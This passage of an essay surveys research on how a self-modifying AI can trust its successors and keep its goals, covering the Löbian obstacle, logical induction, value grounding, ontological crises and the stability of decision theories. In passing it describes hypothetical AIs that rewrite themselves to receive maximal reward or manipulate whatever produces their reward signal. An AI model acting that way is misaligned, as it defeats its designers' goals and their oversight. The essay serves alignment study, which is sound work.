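But the agent can trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. An agent using T₀ has no weaker theory in the series to give its successor, so the chain ends after three rewrites.

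Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only makes the chain longer. Starting with a theory that trusts every theory in the series doesn't solve the problem either, because the first successor must use one of those theories, and only finitely many successors can follow it. Each agent also builds a successor that uses a slightly weaker theory than its own, although the purpose of rewriting was to improve.

The problem extends beyond agents that act only on formal proofs. Schwarz applies Löb's theorem to any "mechanical mind", one whose beliefs a computer program could list, as long as those beliefs are consistent with arithmetic. If such a mind's beliefs imply "if A follows from my beliefs, then A is true", they already imply A. The mind cannot even believe that its beliefs don't imply 0 = 1.

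### Trusting choices one cannot foresee

The agent could avoid the obstacle by working out every action the successor will take and proving each one safe. But it would then be doing all the successor's thinking, and it could never approve a successor more intelligent than itself. In *Vingean reflection*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, an agent meets the Vingean principle by trusting a later self without predicting its choices. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a trip to a new city. You might plan the drive but not each step you will take, because you trust yourself to work out the rest.

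Ordinary Bayesian decision theory cannot model this kind of trust because it assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Under that assumption, an agent that knows its later self will follow the best policy also knows what that policy is.

Demski and Garrabrant describe two problems that a theory of Vingean reflection has to avoid. An agent that trusts its later self because it trusts its own reasoning becomes inconsistent, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. If it instead trusts its later self without a reason, it may be consistent but can put off a task forever, which is called the *procrastination paradox*.

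Suppose an AI has to press a button but can do it on any day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will act only if it has proved that someone will press the button. It concludes that the button will get pressed and does something else. Each later version reasons the same way about the next, so none of them ever presses it.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies agents that resemble Gödel machines and approve a rewrite only if they can prove it is safe. Fallenstein and Soares expect an advanced AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its design alone. Their agent can justify such minor changes under certain assumptions about the outside world.

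### Workarounds within logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer technical ways of avoiding the Löbian obstacle. One uses an endless sequence of theories, with no weakest theory, in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor that uses the next. The obvious version is inconsistent, so the axioms need an extra condition. Such a sequence suits goals like "never let the reactor overheat" better than goals like "press the button some day", because each agent can leave the button to its successor.

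Another method, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every successor use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for the next κ steps. An added axiom says that whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1, provided that κ is greater than zero. The agent can then reason about a successor that will take over one step from now:

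1. The successor will act only if the theory proves that its action is safe for κ steps.
2. By the added axiom, the action will in fact be safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. If building the successor does no harm in the meantime, building it is safe for κ steps from now.

The conclusion has the form that the agent's own rule requires, so the successor can use the same argument to approve its own successor, and no theory gets weaker. The agent can't use this argument to put off pressing the button, because κ might be zero, leaving no later step in which to press it. However, the agent can accept its successor's conclusions only in a version with one step fewer, and its goal must make sense in that form.

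Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say these methods only partly address the underlying puzzle. The agents are satisficers, meaning they accept any action they can prove is good enough. Yudkowsky considers that standard too weak for an agent with limited computing power, but such an agent can't find the best possible action either. Schmidhuber's rule of switching whenever a new program is provably better doesn't specify enough to settle what standard such an agent should use.

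Uncertainty creates a deeper problem. An agent can safely let an untrusted program suggest actions if a trusted verifier checks the proofs, because a valid proof remains valid whatever else the agent learns. But probabilities can change with each new fact, so a verifier could check every calculation and still approve a bad rewrite if the untrusted program mentioned only the evidence in favour of the rewrite. The paper includes only a crude extension to expected utility and leaves open how a self-modifying agent should decide under uncertainty.

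### Probabilities in place of certainty

One alternative to certainty is Christiano and colleagues' 2013 method for assigning probabilities to statements about one's own probabilities. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent theory of this kind can define truth for its own language. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post on Christiano's approach, a theory might still be able to contain an accurate description of the probabilities it assigns. Let P(φ) be the probability assigned to a statement φ. The central principle is:

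if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

Under Christiano's principle, if the probability of φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the reasoner is certain that it does. The principle excludes the endpoints because of sentences such as "you assign this sentence a probability of less than 30%". If the reasoner knew that it assigned exactly 30%, it would know that the sentence was false and should assign it zero. Instead, it assigns 30% but knows this only approximately. It is certain that the figure lies between 29% and 31%, or between 29.9% and 30.1%, but it never learns whether the figure is below 30%, and so never learns whether the sentence is true.

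This small vagueness avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to trust its successor, because the agent can know which probabilities its successor will assign without knowing that they will be accurate.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, presents a method that, unlike Christiano's, is computable. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 60% corresponds to a price of 60 cents. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices. The reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

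Suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements of a certain type at 60 cents when 90% of them turned out true. A trader who noticed could keep buying shares in them indefinitely, making about 30 cents on each on average, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually correct its prices. It can do this before it has proved the individual statements.

By a similar argument, a logical inductor comes to trust its later judgement in the long run. If it learns only that it will later assign a statement a probability of about 80%, it assigns the statement about 80% now. This is a form of Vingean reflection for beliefs, because the inductor doesn't need to foresee the calculations behind its later probability. Löb's theorem is no obstacle, because the inductor never has to be certain that its conclusions are true.

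These guarantees apply only in the long run. At any given time, the reasoner may be badly wrong about the statement it needs for its next rewrite. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't choose actions. Demski and colleagues' 2025 tiling theorems connect this kind of reasoning to choice, though only by assuming much of the trust in advance.

### What a proof would show

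Even a correct proof would show only that a rewrite serves the goal written into the axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's illustrations, a machine's total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular two-bit input is "11". The machine could prove that a rewrite would bring in more such inputs. Whether those inputs have anything to do with human welfare depends on whoever connected the input and wrote the axiom.

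Dai raised this problem in the 2004 exchange, arguing that an AI could not correct a mistake in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function, because it would judge every proposed correction by those same axioms. He added that he didn't see how anyone could safely define a utility function for a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell", though he did not think a Friendly AI had to use a utility function.

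The axioms also have to describe the world correctly. A commenter in the 2011 discussion notes that Gödel machines and similar designs treat their programs as running outside the physical universe. A robot that relied on such a description might prove that a rewrite would improve its mining and then destroy its own computer with its claws.

Ames (2004), another contributor to the SL4 discussion, thought that an AI should check its proofs against reality and accept a small amount of doubt, as people do. Observation could reveal that the claws were damaging the computer, but it would be less useful for finding a mistake in the goal, because the AI would still judge the results by that goal. Accepting a small doubt about each rewrite also lets the risk accumulate over many rewrites, which is the problem that led Yudkowsky to want proofs.

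Steve Rayhawk, who took part in LessWrong discussions of decision theory, suggested trying to prove that an AI will become about as good at recovering from disturbances as if its designers had planned for each one individually. This would require showing that the AI is very likely to learn enough about its designers to work out what they would have wanted, without anything going terribly wrong first. Nobody should expect a proof that an AI will never go wrong, because a sufficiently hostile environment can subvert any physical system.

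Rayhawk's target is closer to Friendliness than the safety condition in the Löbian models because it refers to what the designers would want. But it is much harder to state mathematically, and Rayhawk acknowledged that nobody knew how. He was hopeful because people had found simple mathematical forms for other vague ideas, as Claude Shannon did for surprise with his measure of information. But a real AI would have to approximate any such ideal, so someone would also need to define a good approximation.

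### Do the models resemble real AI?

In the comments on the 2013 post, a critic asked why we should expect to learn anything about the AI systems people will build by studying agents that search for proofs. The critic said one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions. Since there are perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, the critic argued, work on any one of them is very unlikely to be useful, and it would be better to wait until the design of advanced AI is clearer.

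Yudkowsky agreed that the paper was very far from describing a realistic AI. He compared it to explaining how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. That explanation is a long way from Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, but someone who couldn't give it would be too confused about chess to write a program that plays well. He admitted that stable self-modification might not be analogous to chess. He also thought an exact model was useful because people can see where it fails, and this one fails to handle probabilities.

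The critic also pointed out that people change themselves constantly and usually keep their goals fairly stable without any proofs. Yudkowsky replied that people don't make billions of modifications in a row. The critic then asked why an AI would need so many. The argument from accumulating risk is much weaker if an AI makes a few dozen rewrites and people examine each one.

Attempts to turn the theory into software have not gone far. In a reply to reviewers that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published, MIRI described a project led by Ramana Kumar to implement reflection in HOL, software for constructing and checking proofs. MIRI hoped that writing the code would reveal difficulties that were not apparent from the theory. It reported that progress was slow because HOL had several rough edges.

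Some later systems keep Schmidhuber's idea of self-rewriting but replace the proofs with tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on programming tasks. The critic was right that such systems would differ greatly from the agents in the Löbian models. They could still accumulate risk in the way Yudkowsky described, unless their developers can find and reverse a harmful change before the next version builds on it.

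## What justifies the standard by which the AI judges its own rewriting?

Nobody has found a justification for an AI's standards that doesn't rely on standards the AI or its makers already hold. A proof that a rewrite meets the AI's standard doesn't show that the standard is good, and the AI can revise that standard only by applying some standard. An AI can notice when it contradicts itself or when its predictions fail, but it can't rule out faults that its own checks would miss. A Future of Life Institute article on Kumar's work therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that an AI cannot use its own reasoning to determine whether that reasoning is good.

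A second difficulty is that designers have to tie the AI's goals to things in the world in a way that survives changes in how the AI represents the world.

Either difficulty could be called "the grounding problem", and writers use the word "grounding" differently. In 2001, Yudkowsky used it for whatever ties an AI's goals to something outside the AI, such as the reasons in its programmers' minds. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses "anchored" for an AI whose values rest on concepts of intrinsic value, which is a matter of justification. In cognitive science, the "symbol grounding problem" is how symbols come to mean anything, which is closer to reference.

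### An end point that approves of itself

People who think carefully about ethics often adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Stuart Armstrong asks how anyone knows when to stop adjusting. The usual answer is to stop when you no longer want to change anything. Your original values influence where you end up, but the stopping rule doesn't refer to them. You then know that your morality is consistent and that you approve of it, but not whether it is good.

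Armstrong calls this a self-referential convergence criterion and finds it in many AI safety problems. For instance, an AI that has rewritten itself to receive the maximum reward whatever happens has no reason to change again.

He adds that mistakes make such a process likely to stop too early. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. The task becomes much easier if they drop one of these beliefs. The lost value is then unlikely to return, because their remaining values give them no reason to restore it.

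Whether an AI can recover a lost value matters more than how often it loses one. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of losing a certain value in each round of revision. If it also has a 10% chance per round of recovering the value once lost, it will hold the value about 91% of the time in the long run (0.10 ÷ 0.11). If it can never recover the value, it will almost certainly lose it eventually.

A bad starting premise can do the same damage even if the AI revises itself without error. Imagine two seed AIs that both value human welfare. Each assesses a proposed new version of itself by predicting what that version would do and scoring the results by its current standard, and accepts the version if it scores higher. The seeds differ only in how much they discount future benefits. The first discounts them by 0.3% a year, and the second by 3% because its programmer misplaced the decimal point.

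Both consider a project that would cost 100 units of welfare now and produce 1,000 units in a hundred years:

- first seed: 1,000 ÷ 1.003¹⁰⁰ ≈ 741, so the project is worth 641 units after its cost
- second seed: 1,000 ÷ 1.03¹⁰⁰ ≈ 52, so the project is worth −48 units

Each then considers adopting the other's rate. The first seed predicts that it would reject the project and miss out on 641 units, while the second predicts that it would accept the project and lose 48. Each keeps its own rate and stops revising. They agree about all the facts, so no measurement could settle the dispute, and greater intelligence would only make their calculations more accurate. Each seed endorses its own premise, as with the decision theories that Arbital describes.

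In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader suggested forbidding revisions that make an AI's morality less complex, which would stop it from simply dropping values. Armstrong recalled suggesting something similar himself. Another reader pointed out that if someone with different moral rules for people of different races replaced them with a single set for everyone, their morality would become simpler and more consistent. Most of us would call that an improvement, but the rule would forbid it. The rule also wouldn't help the second seed, since 3% is no simpler than 0.3%.

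Other commenters doubted that values should settle at all. Human societies have never reached a final set of values, and one commenter proposed asking how we want values to change instead of where they should end up. In reply to a related comment, Armstrong said that an inconsistent morality is unstable in an agent that can improve itself. Even an AI that could keep changing its values indefinitely would need a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

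Armstrong lists four broad kinds of solution. Designers could reduce errors during the process, specify the right values in advance, keep the AI close to where it started, or work out what bad end points have in common and steer away from them. Reducing errors wouldn't help the second seed, which revises itself without error. The other three require a judgement from outside the process about which values are right, how far is too far, or which end points are bad.

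### Tracing a standard back to its source

An AI could also ask where its standards came from. Yudkowsky's *rule of derivative validity* is "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." In his example, an AI sets out to type "friendly" and finds that a stray letter has turned the word into "frqendly". Unless the AI has a specific reason to think the accident improved the word, it should delete the "q" and carry on. He wants the AI to treat flaws in its own design the same way, whether they come from radiation flipping a bit in its memory, a faulty line of code or a programmer's misunderstanding.

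This rule would help the second seed. If it learned that its programmer had meant 0.3%, it would regard the 3% as a typing error and correct it, even though the correction looks like a loss of 48 units by its present standard.

The AI can consider the reasoning behind what a programmer types. Suppose she tells it that something is moral, and it works out that she reached this conclusion from a moral principle and a false factual belief. The AI can keep the principle, correct the belief, and derive what she would have concluded without the mistake.

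Yudkowsky also wanted the rule to protect against an AI deciding that its programmers were completely wrong about its purpose. The AI got its whole idea of having a purpose from them, so if their thinking is worthless, its own design is too. If it claims to have found a source of morality outside humanity, it has to explain where that source came from. He accepts that this argument would not persuade a mind not built to care about it.

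He concedes that the rule has a serious flaw because there is no first valid cause. Nothing that existed shortly after the Big Bang was a valid source of goals, yet he thinks humans are, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. Supposing that humans reflect some timeless ideal doesn't solve the problem, because something would still have to make the ideal valid. If the AI applied the rule without limit, it would have no reason to want anything, including to apply the rule.

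Yudkowsky considers two solutions. The AI could accept that an invalid cause once had a valid effect, or it could use the rule only to correct errors it can definitely identify. He says he is "slightly shaky" on this part. The second option would let the AI fix a misplaced decimal point, but not overrule a programmer who sincerely believed in 3%.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to base its standards on what humans have in common, so that they don't depend on one programmer's opinions. He expects selfish desires mostly to cancel out across humanity, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones add up. That is plausible for selfishness, but a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as impatience, would also add up.

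The AI would then have to decide which shared human traits are mistakes. For this, Yudkowsky relies on the goal system to evaluate its own parts, which he calls *renormalization*. He says this differs from a belief that justifies itself, because several deep principles have to support one another and the AI starts out biased against circular arguments. An AI built this way would probably reject an isolated piece of bad data, but it would have much more trouble with an error that affected most of its principles.

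### Doing what the creator would want

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai suggested another rule for an AI: "do what my creator would want me to do". He was considering two people who each write an AI that will face problems such as Newcomb's. The two AIs will then play the prisoner's dilemma against each other once, without seeing each other's code. Dai thought both programmers would want their AIs to defect, even if this meant adding an exception to a logical decision theory, and he wanted a rule that needed no exceptions.

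Under his rule, the AI imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to write a table listing the best response to every possible input. It looks up its present input in the imaginary table and gives the response listed there. The rule needs no exceptions, because the creator would already have included them in the table.

Another commenter suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory. The name fits because the AI's choices are only as good as the standards its creator would use to fill in the table. Dai conjectured that a creator using timeless decision theory would get an AI equivalent to one using that theory. A creator using CDT would get an AI that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. That AI would still be reflectively consistent, so it would see nothing wrong with the standards it had inherited.

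Steve Rayhawk asked what an AI, S, should do if its creator, R, also had a creator, Q. Rayhawk's intuition was that one kind of reflective consistency would require S to use Q's beliefs, even where R's were different. Suppose S faces counterfactual mugging, and that Q thought the coin was fair while R was 95% confident of heads. Paying is the better policy by Q's beliefs and refusing is better by R's, so S should refuse under Dai's rule but pay according to Rayhawk's intuition. By the same intuition, if Q also had a creator, S would have to use that creator's beliefs instead.

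Rayhawk added that S is constantly creating its own later states, so it should have the same relation to its past selves as to R or Q, and calling one of them the "creator" shouldn't affect its decisions. He didn't know how to state this in a form that someone could prove or refute. Like derivative validity, the chain gives no reason to stop at a particular creator.

The rule has another problem if the creator is human. One commenter objected that a human creator is running "BRAINS, not a decision theory". The commenter also warned against the naturalistic fallacy, which is roughly inferring how things should be from how they are. Dai replied that the AI could approximate its creator with a selection of decision theories, priors and utility functions, but said he was only exploring the idea, not recommending it as a design.

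*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar objection to AI systems that imitate people, since what people do may not be right. It argues for anchoring an AI in concepts of intrinsic value instead. This avoids copying bad behaviour, but somebody still has to choose the concepts.

In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano proposes a more flexible form of deference, in which the AI would treat its decision theory and prior as temporary and replace them with whatever people would endorse after reflection. He notes that designers already need ways to make an AI defer to human values, and that the same methods could cover decision theory. But Armstrong's worry about reflective equilibrium also applies to these people, who may stop at a bad answer because it satisfies them.

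### Starting from the standards one has

Yudkowsky later asked the same question about ordinary reasoning in his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen on thousands of other days, but this assumes that the future will be like the past. Appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, relies on the same assumption if we trust the razor because it worked before.

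Yudkowsky's 2008 answer is to use the reasoning we already have, including to examine and improve that reasoning, because we have nothing else to use. This aims for less than what he thought people wanted in 2001, which was a meaning of life that could be "explained to a rock". A rock has no standards to start from, so no argument could persuade it. The 2008 approach only needs to work for a mind that already reasons fairly well.

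The obvious objection is that the approach is circular. An agent that expected the future to be *unlike* the past could defend its rule in the same way, by arguing that the rule has always failed before and so should work next time. A person with a brain injury may hold a delusion that becomes firmer the more he thinks about it. We can see what is wrong in both cases, but only by using our own standards. Yudkowsky distinguishes between examining your reasoning with all the reasoning you have and using a claim to prove itself. The distinction is real, but nobody has turned it into a test that reliably separates good circular arguments from bad ones.

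Circularity is a smaller problem for people than for the designers of an AI. People can't choose how they start out reasoning, and most start out fairly similar, so they can often correct one another. The designers of a seed AI have to choose its first standards, and the AI might never meet another mind whose correction it would accept. If the second seed were told to begin with the standards it has, its discount rate would stay at 3%.

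### When the AI's picture of the world changes

Even an AI with well-justified goals could fail if it lost track of what those goals referred to. Dai's design for UDT requires someone to translate human preferences about the physical universe into preferences about how a program runs. Dai called doing this faithfully a "major open problem". None of a program's millions of steps is labeled "person" or "pain", so somebody has to specify which patterns count as each.

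One commenter explained why programmers can't just write the answer down. People can use their preferences but can't state them in full, and computers can do enormous calculations only after someone has stated the problem. A Friendly AI would need both the human preferences and the computing power, and ordinary programming can't combine them.

The translation also has to still work after the agent makes new discoveries. An *ontology* here is an agent's model of what exists. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no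 clearly defined atoms, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a stand-in for them. The agent might also manipulate whatever produces the reward.

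He proposes translating the goal instead. His method builds a map, φ, that matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old one and gives each match a probability. If U is the old utility function, the value of a new state is the probability-weighted average of U over its matches. To find a good map, a program also searches for a reverse map from old states to new ones, then tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. For example, it translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will see, and adjusts both maps to make the differences as small as possible.

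De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs gives these results, with a last column added here for a different goal:

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value if the goal was place 4 (right end) | Value if the goal was place 3 |
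|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as we would hope. But this case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. If its goal had been place 3 of the old corridor, the programmers might have meant "third from the left" or "next to the right end". These were the same place in the old corridor but are different in the new one. The map sends the agent next to the right end, even if the programmers meant third from the left.

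The search also found several maps that small changes couldn't improve, so an agent that ran the search only once might end up with a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, which is a significant restriction for an AI that redesigns itself. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

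More recent work looks for concepts that are certain to survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. The variable has to meet two conditions:

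- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, one part of what you observe tells you nothing more about the other parts.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from any one part alone.

Temperature meets both conditions for well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium. Once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything about the details of one portion from the details of another, and each portion has the same temperature. A coin's exact bias meets only the first condition. It accounts for everything two batches of a thousand flips have in common, but you can't determine it exactly from either batch.

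The proof uses the fact that Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so it contains all the information that the parts share. Alice can work out her variable from any part, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable determines it. The two conditions are also necessary. Bob could choose the first part or the second as his variable, so Alice needs a variable that she could recover from either. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

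This suggests that the agent with the room might keep its goal. Temperature could remain a usable concept in its quantum model, even if atoms didn't, if the old and new models made the same predictions about the relevant observations. But an agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better, so the guarantee covers only observations where the two still agree.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents "a first answer" and mentions Eisenstat's work on *condensation*, which studies how concepts form out of an agent's predictions. It also describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel that makes agreement on predictions more plausible for capable agents. Under the theorem, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an accurate predictive model of its environment. The model's error shrinks in proportion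 to 1/√n when the goals chain together *n* smaller ones.

But Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist, and it is far from obvious that human welfare is one. We can't tell how well one person is doing by looking at another, the way we can tell a room's temperature from a thermometer in one corner.

A bad translation can also lead to the kind of false convergence Armstrong describes. If the agent in the corridor was supposed to stand third from the left but now wants to stand next to the right end, it will judge any later change to its goal by how often that change gets it to the wrong place. It has a reason to return to the original goal only if it still cares what its programmers meant and has some record of what that was.

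## Is reflective stability a good reason to accept a decision theory?

Stability is a weak reason to prefer one decision theory to another. A theory that recommends its own replacement seems to fail by its own standard, and designers have practical reasons to want a theory that an AI will keep. But the instability may come from the agent's situation, and a stable theory can recommend very bad choices. In some problems, a theory is stable only if it recommends something that the agent knows will leave it worse off.

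CDT shows why instability looks like a defect. By CDT's own standard, someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week should adopt a rule of taking one box, and she can't dismiss this as a rival theory's verdict. Recommending its own replacement seems to count against a theory, even though recommending itself would count little in its favor. This argument requires a theory only to be reflectively consistent, not reflectively stable.

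A stable theory also spares an agent from having to bind itself in advance. A CDT agent that wants to leave Newcomb's $1,000 behind must arrange for something to force it to do so, such as the assistant with a gun in Arbital's example, before the predictor makes its guess. In a conversation that MIRI published, Soares finds a similar pattern in New Year's resolutions. A dieter would like to skip her diet today and let her later selves make up for it. If she follows CDT and expects them to reason as she does, she gives up the diet, because eating well today won't cause them to eat well tomorrow. If she follows FDT, she treats today's choice as settling theirs too, and keeps to the diet without needing a constraint such as a locked fridge.

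In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a version of CDT that chooses whole policies and ignores some of what the agent has observed. Barnett argues that ignoring observations becomes a virtue when an agent has to give reliable assurances, which the stranded traveller in the desert could not give.

### Is an agent at fault for being unable to commit itself?

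The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that cases like Satan's Apple don't count against standard decision theory. If Eve can bind herself, she will commit to accepting some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden with most of the apple. They think this ability is useful, but that an agent who lacks it isn't thereby irrational. In their words, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind."

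Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory.

The principle would help CDT in a case based on an old story about an appointment with Death. A man stands in the desert, an hour's walk from both Damascus and Aleppo. Death is waiting in the city he was reliably predicted to choose. Nightfall is five hours away, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so if he follows CDT, he turns round. He wanders for four unpleasant hours before going to the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

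It would also help EDT. Suppose the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent will bet on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games, she can expect to lose $7. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7. An EDT agent who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before hearing any predictions.

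But the principle doesn't affect CDT and EDT equally. If Newcomb's predictor made its guess before the agent was born, no commitment she makes can affect what is in the boxes, so a CDT agent gets only $1,000 even if she can bind herself, while an EDT agent gets $1 million.

Meacham rejects the principle because adding the option of binding oneself creates a different decision problem. Telling Eve that she would be fine if she could bind herself only tells her that she would be fine in another situation. Similarly, he argues that although omniscience would be useful, that doesn't excuse a theory whose advice is bad for people who lack it.

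He accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. Some theories do avoid these results, though. His example is *committal decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the start. It ranks complete strategies, *CS*, by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

where *ic* and *iu* are her initial degrees of belief and utilities. Following this rule, Eve stops after finitely many pieces without having made any pledge. Like UDT, the rule judges later choices from a standpoint that doesn't move.

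Meacham admits that the rule has its own problems. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so committal decision theory recommends going. This would be less of a risk for an AI that reliably carries out its own policies than for a person, but an AI with faulty code could make the same mistake.

Meacham's answer to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne is convincing, within limits. Bad advice is still bad when an agent can't bind itself. But Meacham counts such results as one kind of drawback among many, and allows that a standard theory may still be the best available.

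The ability to bind oneself can even be harmful. *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (Schwarz 2021) describes a two-stage game. An opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. A second box is empty. The agent can take one box, take both, or let a fair coin decide, and the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land. In the second stage, before seeing what she has won, she must bet on whether the predictor correctly foresaw how many boxes she took. If she bets that it did, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it didn't, she wins $75 or loses $25.

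If she makes the two choices separately, she can take one box, be sure that the predictor foresaw this, bet on its accuracy, and get $125. If she has to choose a plan for both stages at once, she can't settle on that one under CDT. Once she expects to follow it, she believes the $100 is in the box, so she calculates that taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would bring $175. The only plan that still looks best after she has adopted it is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. This is worth $75 on average, so controlling both choices at once costs her $50.

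Schwarz calls such situations unusual, since the extra control matters only by changing what the predictor is likely to have put in the box. But they still contradict the stability test's assumption that a choice between whole plans is always a better guide than choices made along the way.

A 2024 online debate about what updatelessness can achieve led to the same assumption. Philosophers distinguish a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts her later choices and plans around them, from a *resolute* one, who makes the best plan and sticks to it. One participant called a theory dynamically stable if it always acts as its resolute version would. Dai pointed out that a sophisticated chooser never fails to follow her plan, but would still rewrite herself before the coin toss in counterfactual mugging if she could. Another participant replied that the definition of stability sounded question-begging,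 and asked whether instability was a normative problem.

That is a serious challenge. A sophisticated chooser knows before the toss that she will refuse to pay Omega, and makes no plans that depend on paying. To call her irrational, we would have to assume that her judgement before the toss has authority over her judgement after it, and someone who rejects UDT will reject that assumption too.

### Can a correct theory recommend its own replacement?

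Parfit held that a theory can be true even if, by its own standards, people should stop believing it. Philosophers call such a theory *self-effacing*. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, explains how this is possible by distinguishing a *criterion of rightness* from a *decision procedure*. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, some people who become convinced of utilitarianism may do less good as a result, perhaps because others stop trusting them.

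MacAskill treats CDT as a criterion and suggests applying it to everything we can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even when, because other people can tell what someone is like or will play again, a cooperative character is the right one to have. On this view, a CDT agent that rewrites itself is following CDT, so the rewrite is not evidence against the theory.

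Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to separate the correct decision theory from the best one to follow. They ask readers to imagine hiding textbooks from a daughter in case she adopts the "correct" theory and does worse in life. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his child to follow depends on the situations she will face. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory. He adds that the best procedure for her wouldn't be any of the standard theories, because no brain can do their calculations at every moment. The same would be true of an AI with limited computing power, so the best procedure to program into it would be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT.

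Arguments about exploitation have a similar limit. In a post he co-wrote, Jesse Clifton points out that these arguments can show that an agent must behave as if it had a certain prior and utility function, but not how it must reach its decisions.

However, self-effacement is harder to accept in a machine than in a person. A utilitarian who lives by rules of thumb can still use utilitarianism to check whether the rules are working. A CDT agent that has become Son-of-CDT won't go back to CDT, because it judges any further rewrite by its new standard. CDT might still be the correct criterion, but the AI would no longer use it.

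The researcher Ben Garfinkel has described the dispute as a conflict between two principles, both of which seem plausible at first:

- **Don't Make Things Worse:** it is not rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse.
- **No Self-Effacement:** a correct theory does not recommend its own abandonment.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows why a theory can't satisfy both. The agent sees whether the million is there before choosing:

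| | First box holds $1,000,000 | First box is empty |
|---|---|---|
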